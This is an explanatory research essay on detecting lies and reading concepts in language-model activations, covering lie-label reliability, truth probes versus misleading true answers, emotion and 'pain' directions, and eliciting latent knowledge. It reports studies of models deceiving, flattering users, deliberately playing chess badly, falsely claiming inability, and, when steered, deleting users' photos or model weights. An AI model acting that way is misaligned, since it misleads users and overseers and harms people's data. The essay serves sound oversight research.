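In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a report on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is in practice to label lies correctly. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to elicit lies. For each question, they recorded the model's answer in a neutral setting and checked whether its responses under pressure contradicted that answer. When they then gave GPT-5 the results and all the available information about the correct answers, about a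 quarter of the labels changed.

The labels were least stable for some kinds of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In one setting, which tested whether models judge a message differently if they seem to have written it themselves, the review changed 46% of the labels. The original labels had counted any change of answer in the suggested direction as a lie. But a model that is unsure and picks between two answers at random will give the unsuggested answer first and the suggested one second a quarter of the time, even if the suggestion has no effect on it. Hopkins and colleagues found that GPT-5's labels often matched their own judgement better, but say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

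Looking for false statements also misses deception by other means. In an American court case, a lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, which was true but concealed his own past accounts. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, uses this case to dispute Smith and colleagues' claim that detecting every known falsehood would catch every case of strategic deception.

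Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that isn't false. Two of the three models he tested could pick the misleading answer when he asked for one and gave them two examples. Gemma-2-9B did so for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 67, but Mistral-7B for only 22. He also trained truth probes on several thousand true and false statements, either alone or as answers to questions. The table shows how often they classified each kind of answer as false:

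| Model and training text | Lies (%) | Misleading answers (%) | Honest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statements alone | 84 | 54 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with questions | 84 | 74 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, statements alone | 84 | 47 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B, with questions | 80 | 64 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B, statements alone | 79 | 57 | 28 |
| Mistral-7B, with questions | 65 | 82 | 19 |

The probes trained on statements alone missed about half of the misleading answers. A good truth probe should classify all of these answers as true, so we need to explain why the probes flagged so many. Berger suggests that the probes trained with questions may have picked up on deceptiveness as well as falsehood. However, he measured activations while the models read the answers, with no instruction to deceive, so there was no deceptive intent to detect. Many of the misleading answers also avoid the question.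 For example, the answer about what hippos eat describes the prey of African predators. The probes may have reacted to answers that don't fit the question, which Berger could test by including irrelevant answers that are not misleading.

A second workaround is to take labels from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so a probe that detects only written plans would get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues think the method is sound for current models, which struggle to deceive in complicated ways without writing out a plan. They doubt that more capable models will have this limitation.

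Researchers could also train a belief into a model and then train it to deny that belief. Training on invented documents doesn't always make a model accept a false fact, particularly an implausible one, so researchers still have to check what the model believes, which is harder once they have trained it to hide the answer. There is a similar problem with a model trained to give wrong answers after the word "Bob". It may believe that those answers are wrong, or it may have learned that the word changes which answers are right. Mallen and colleagues' probes show that information about the correct answer remains in the activations, but that alone doesn't establish which answer the model believes.

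Another suggestion is to study models that act as well as talk. If a model tells its user that a program works but keeps trying to repair it, its actions are evidence of what it believes. We make the same inference about animals, but we already know roughly what animals want. Researchers are often unsure of both a model's beliefs and its goals, and odd behaviour in natural settings has many more innocent explanations.

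A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can confirm it without reliable examples of strategic deception. Hopkins and colleagues tested whether training on some kinds of lie helps detect others. They trained Gemma 3 models, not probes, on half of their kinds of lie to say whether a transcript contained a lie. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on new examples of the same kinds. On the other kinds, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model.

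Detectors trained on models that falsely claimed they couldn't draw pictures with text characters also worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess. Detectors trained on factual lies failed on role play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned superficial features of each setting. They also consider that some of the labels may be wrong. If a model playing a press officer comes to believe the company's story about a product recall, its statements aren't lies, and a detector that doesn't flag them is correct.

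## When the labels assume the model's categories

A wrong label can make a lie detector appear to fail. A problem is harder to notice when every label is right but the labels divide the examples differently than the model does. The probe for the window side and door side of a room had this problem because the robot vacuum's network represented only coordinates.

### The argument

The general argument has two premises:

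1. A supervised probe can return only the distinctions in its labels.
2. Many different internal categories can agree with those labels on the test data.

It follows that a good score doesn't show that the model divides the world as the labels do.

The first premise is close to true by definition, since a probe trained on "carpet" and "bare floor" can't identify a third kind of floor. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model has a similar limit when researchers restrict the modelling function φ to functions that people can understand. One of their examples is a network that predicts the next character in Amazon reviews and has a neuron that tracks sentiment. Human labellers supply φ by judging the sentiment of each review. If the network instead sorted the reviewers by a property that no person could describe, that sorting would not qualify as a world model under this version of the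 definition.

Researchers can't make a probe succeed just by choosing labels, because the activations have to support the distinction. In a model trained on Othello games, a linear probe failed on "black or white" but succeeded on "mine or yours". A trained probe also scores kinds of input that its labels never covered, so its results can still surprise researchers.

Real examples support the second premise. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. On a test set of anglers' photographs, the labels "fish" and "fingers gripping something" would apply to nearly the same images. They also describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network used a method based on waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect, rather than adding the digits and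 carrying as people might.

Requiring a simple probe rules out fewer alternatives than we might expect. There are 1,024 ways to give yes-or-no labels to ten positions on a floor. If no three positions lie on a line, a straight boundary can produce only 92 of them. But a linear probe on nine or more activations can usually produce all 1,024, and a language model's layer has thousands of activations. Held-out examples therefore have to rule out most of the alternatives, and they can rule out only categories that disagree with the labels on those examples.

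Transfer tests and interventions narrow the choice further. Photographs of fish on ice would separate "fish" from "fingers", and an intervention can rule out properties that the network doesn't use. With enough such tests, a researcher can exclude any rival category that would give a different result somewhere, but only after thinking of that category. The argument is therefore sound when applied to a score alone, but weaker once the score has survived these tests.

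### Labels that come from the model

Using the model's own answers as labels avoids imposing human categories, but it introduces another error by guaranteeing some agreement between the probe and the labels.

Jayabahu's secret-bit game shows how large this effect can be. On trials where the rewarded Gemma lied to rivals, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit. It would have scored 0.994 if the labels had been Gemma's own answers. That high score would be little evidence of what Gemma represents as true. The probe read the last layer, where the activations largely determine the answer, so it could score well just by predicting what Gemma was about to write.

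A model can also write the examples. Barenholtz reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion or using direct synonyms. They then averaged Claude's activations over the stories for each emotion. Because the same model wrote the stories and produced the activations, the stories labelled "desperate" reflect what Claude associates with desperation.

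Barenholtz tested the procedure on stories from a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and represented each story much more simply, as the average of its static word vectors. The stories covered 12 emotions. On new topics, these averages separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Directions made only from the vectors for the emotion words, without any stories, still had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

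Banning an emotion's name leaves the words that usually go with it. The original study's example for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The same was true of human-written Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, where removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the static vectors' AUROC by only about 0.01.

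These results show that word associations are enough to sort such stories by emotion, but they don't rule out that Claude represents more than those associations. Sofroniew and colleagues also varied one quantity while keeping the wording nearly constant, and changed Claude's behaviour by editing its activations. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't address either result.

Using a related model as the judge guarantees agreement less strongly, but the effect is harder to measure. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) compared language models and a human as judges of sparse autoencoder features. Each judge saw a set of texts and had to find the only one that did not activate a given feature. Across 56 features, the accuracies of the four larger language models correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.91, and with the human's at 0.77 to 0.84.

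The gap doesn't establish that language models share blind spots, because it could come from sampling error. The human judged only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature, whereas each model judged 100, and small samples lower correlations. Suppose all the judges found the same features equally hard, with a true accuracy that averaged 60% and had a standard deviation of 20 points. Sampling error alone would then give a correlation of about 0.95 between two models, but only about 0.85 between a model and a person who judged 15 sets.

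### The pain axis

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 language models with 2 to 72 billion weights. Their main dataset has 200 sentences, each ending with "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls, which describe fear, other negative emotions, bad states of the world, painless bodily sensations or neutral facts. The direction is

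v = mean activations for pain − mean activations for all controls.

They then removed from v the main directions in which the control sentences vary. The resulting vector separated held-out pain sentences from controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00.

To test whether v represents pain in particular or distress in general, Tagliabue and colleagues compared it with a direction for fear, which they computed by subtracting neutral sentences from fearful ones. The average cosine similarity was only 0.12, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. But the controls for pain included the fearful sentences, so subtracting them had already removed some of what pain and fear share. When they computed both directions by subtracting only neutral sentences, the similarity rose to 0.58. The similarity between pain and negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77.

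For example, suppose three activations measure distress, injury and threat. Neutral sentences give (0, 0, 0), painful ones (1, 1, 0) and fearful ones (1, 0, 1).

- If we subtract the neutral sentences from both, the directions for pain and fear are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5.
- If the controls for pain are half fearful and half neutral, their mean is (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the pain direction becomes (0.5, 1, −0.5). Its similarity to fear is 0.

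The model's activations are the same in both cases, but one figure measures how much pain and fear have in common and the other measures what is left after removing some of that overlap. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that the model itself represents pain and fear separately. Tagliabue and colleagues report that the figure depends on this removal, and argue that the remainder is still consistent across models and distinct from the other negative states.

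In the example, the second pain direction has a negative value for threat. The subtraction may also explain why, in the real models, the opposite end of the pain direction promotes the words "fear" and "concern" as well as "calm" and "relaxed". Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that calm and concern may both be forms of vigilance, but subtracting fearful sentences could produce the same mixture. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that in one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, the pain direction is more similar to joy (0.24) than to anger (0.16). The subtraction may be responsible here too, because the controls contained many angry sentences but had no category for joy.

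### What word vectors reproduce

Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word vectors, averaged over each sentence. They separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the best keyword method. The similarities between directions also changed in almost the same way as in the language models:

| Representation | Pain and fear, original method | Pain and fear, both against neutral | Pain and negative emotion, original method | Pain and negative emotion, both against neutral | Pain and sadness, original method |
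|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (mean) | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| GloVe | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| fastText | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

The numbers in the first four columns mainly reflect the sentences and the subtraction, since static word vectors produce much the same numbers. The language models differ from the static vectors in the overlap with sadness. They also separate pain from intense positive experiences in every case, whereas the static vectors do so only weakly (AUROC 0.66 to 0.71).

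In the latest version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues confirm that static vectors separate the sentences but argue that they miss other properties of the pain direction. Freely worded sentences and sentences built from a fixed template gave similar directions in the language models (0.61), but much less similar ones in static vectors (0.14 to 0.30). They also scored 420 short conversations. In the language models, harm directed at the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than a user's suffering. In four sets of static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

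This is good evidence that averaged word vectors can't explain the whole finding. It doesn't rule out associations that depend on word order and on who is speaking, because averaging almost erases the difference between "You're an idiot" and "I'm an idiot".

"Pain" also may not be the best name for what the direction tracks. Conversations in which a user described physical pain, such as a broken arm or a migraine, scored lowest of the 21 types (−1.43), below casual chat. Gaslighting the model scored highest (0.85), followed by repeatedly rejecting its work (0.72). Tagliabue and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction concerns harm to the model itself, but the label "being blamed or rejected" would fit the ranking about as well.

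The researchers tested whether the target mattered by rewriting insults, harsh critiques and denials of personhood so that users aimed them at themselves. The scores then rose only about half as far above those for neutral conversations. The target therefore matters, but the wording may account for much of the remaining rise. The researchers also concede that the main comparison can't separate the model's own pain from that of whoever is speaking, because they measured activations just before the model replied.

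Interventions showed that the direction affects behaviour. Tagliabue and colleagues added it to the activations of three Qwen 2.5 models and let them choose between buttons. The models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without the intervention. Random directions and a fear direction of the same length had much smaller effects. But the researchers conclude that the choices look more like a breakdown in avoiding harm than an attempt to escape pain, which is a reason to doubt the direction's name.

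Labels based on the models' own descriptions would not settle the matter, because they would depend on the models' most recent training. Before the button experiment, the Qwen models almost always replied that, as AIs, they felt no pain, so the researchers used 1,684 examples to train them out of this response.

### Translating knowledge or predicting the labeller

A probe trained on human labels may learn to predict what the labellers would say instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the security camera will show. A second network, the reporter, takes the first one's activations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure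 of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these training cases right. A direct translator works out where the diamond is from the predictor's own categories. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator checks which points contain the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

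When labellers make mistakes, the simulator matches more of the labels than an accurate translator does, because it copies those mistakes. Li and colleagues' sentiment example has the same ambiguity. Labellers see the review but not its author, so a probe that matches their labels might detect either what the author felt or what a reader would infer.

Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching the predictor's categories to human ones "ontology identification". Preferring the simpler reporter favours the translator only when the predictor's categories are close enough to ours. In that case the translator needs to define only a few concepts, whereas the simulator needs a model of how people reason about the whole scene. The translator becomes more complex as the predictor's categories move further from ours, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. The simulator stays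 the same size, so it eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

They are more hopeful about penalising slow reporters, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer quickly. Another proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to check whether a reporter's activations help a second model predict people's behaviour, as we would expect a simulator's activations to do. A translator might fail this check too, since it also has to encode human concepts.

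All of this concerns the worst case, since Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a method fails. They are unsure whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on easy questions mostly matched the correct answers on hard ones, but those questions used familiar human concepts.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that no training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents can guarantee an honest one, even if people evaluate every training answer correctly. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent share the same variables, so sharing categories isn't enough to guarantee honesty.

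*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is more encouraging. If human features are a linear function of the model's features, the ambiguity disappears once the cases that people understand are varied enough. Suppose a reporter's score is a × carpet + b × darkness, where each feature is 0 or 1. If every carpet in the training set is dark and every bare floor is pale, the labels determine only a + b. Adding one pale carpet determines a and b separately. However, the result depends heavily on the linear assumption, and Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases with no such simple translation.

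The Alignment Forum discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* asks how a small set of answers could contain enough information to identify human concepts. One reply is that some of the information comes from assuming that a true boundary exists. That assumption would be more plausible if different learners tended to find the same boundaries.

### Whether different learners converge

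Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture or type of data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), their evidence is that more capable models tend to have more similar activations. If people also arrive at this shared picture, human labels have a good chance of matching a model's categories.

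*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can appear more similar without being so. First, chance similarity grows with the number of activations relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible layer pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper networks will tend to be higher by chance alone.

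To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which input in one network corresponds to which in the other, then repeat the comparison, including the choice of layers. They count only similarity above the shuffled level. After this correction, the rise in similarity across whole sets of activations largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained, but agreement about the distances between those neighbours did not. For unrelated networks, the expected overlap between two lists of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs.

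Shuffling rules out chance as the explanation for similarity between models, but not a shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights using CKA, a measure of overall similarity with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained models, so training had made the models less alike, at least by this measure. The trained models were also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

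However, there is evidence that image and text representations share some structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a method that aligns them without any matched pairs, using a single rotation or reflection after rescaling, which would hardly work otherwise. But the same overview reports that four recent studies, each with its own criterion, reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

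Even strong agreement between networks about which items are neighbours would support the use of human labels only indirectly, because labels mark boundaries and the networks could still put those in different places. Two people can agree that teal lies next to turquoise and still disagree about which of them is green. Comparing networks with each other also doesn't show whether people share the same structure.

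### Looking for categories without labels

Researchers can try to avoid assuming the model's categories by splitting a network into parts before asking what each part does. Sparse autoencoders do the splitting without labels. Du and colleagues trained them on an eight-layer Othello network, then looked for features that matched the state of each square, which they labelled empty, own disc or opponent's disc. They repeated this with ten random starting points, each time taking the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7.

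Scoring therefore still depends on the labels. A feature that tracked an unfamiliar but useful property of the board would appear in the results only if it also happened to predict a labelled square.

Du and colleagues also searched for features that predict whether a disc is stable, meaning neither player can flip it for the rest of the game. Using an AUROC threshold of 0.8, they found the most matches in layers 2 to 4. The features varied between random starting points, and the researchers concede that they may represent simpler properties, such as arrangements of discs at edges and corners.

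A feature that recorded only how far the game had progressed could also pass this threshold, because discs become stable during the game and then stay stable. If a corner is equally likely to be filled at any point in the game, and the test positions are spread evenly over the game, then game progress alone would predict whether the corner is stable with an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Comparing the features with the move number would test this explanation.

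Another approach is to derive the labels from the process that generated the data. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states and known probabilities. For any sequence, they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state, and they found that a linear function of the activations recovered these beliefs.

For example, suppose a robot vacuum's motor is loud 80% of the time on carpet and 20% of the time on tiles, and the floor stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9. An observer who initially gives carpet a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.8 after hearing a loud motor. One step later, before the observer hears anything more, the probability becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Both values are calculated from the stated probabilities, so no human labeller has to decide what counts as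 carpet.

In this simple case the belief is a linear function of the probability that the next sound will be loud, so finding it might show only that the network is computing its next prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process in which different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead. Their method still requires knowing the generating process, which nobody knows for ordinary text. It also compares the network with an ideal observer, so a network that predicted well in some other way could score badly.

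A third approach tests whether people can learn a model's concepts. Schut and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. To find its concepts, they looked for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and kept the ones that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved positions selected to illustrate the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and solved new ones. They picked AlphaZero's moves more often after studying.

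This test doesn't require anyone to name the concept in advance, and a meaningless direction should not help a player with new positions. But four players are a small sample, and practice alone might improve their results. A comparison group that studied strong moves unrelated to the concept would help to separate the effect of practice from the effect of learning the concept. The test would also reject any concept that AlphaZero relied on but no grandmaster could grasp.
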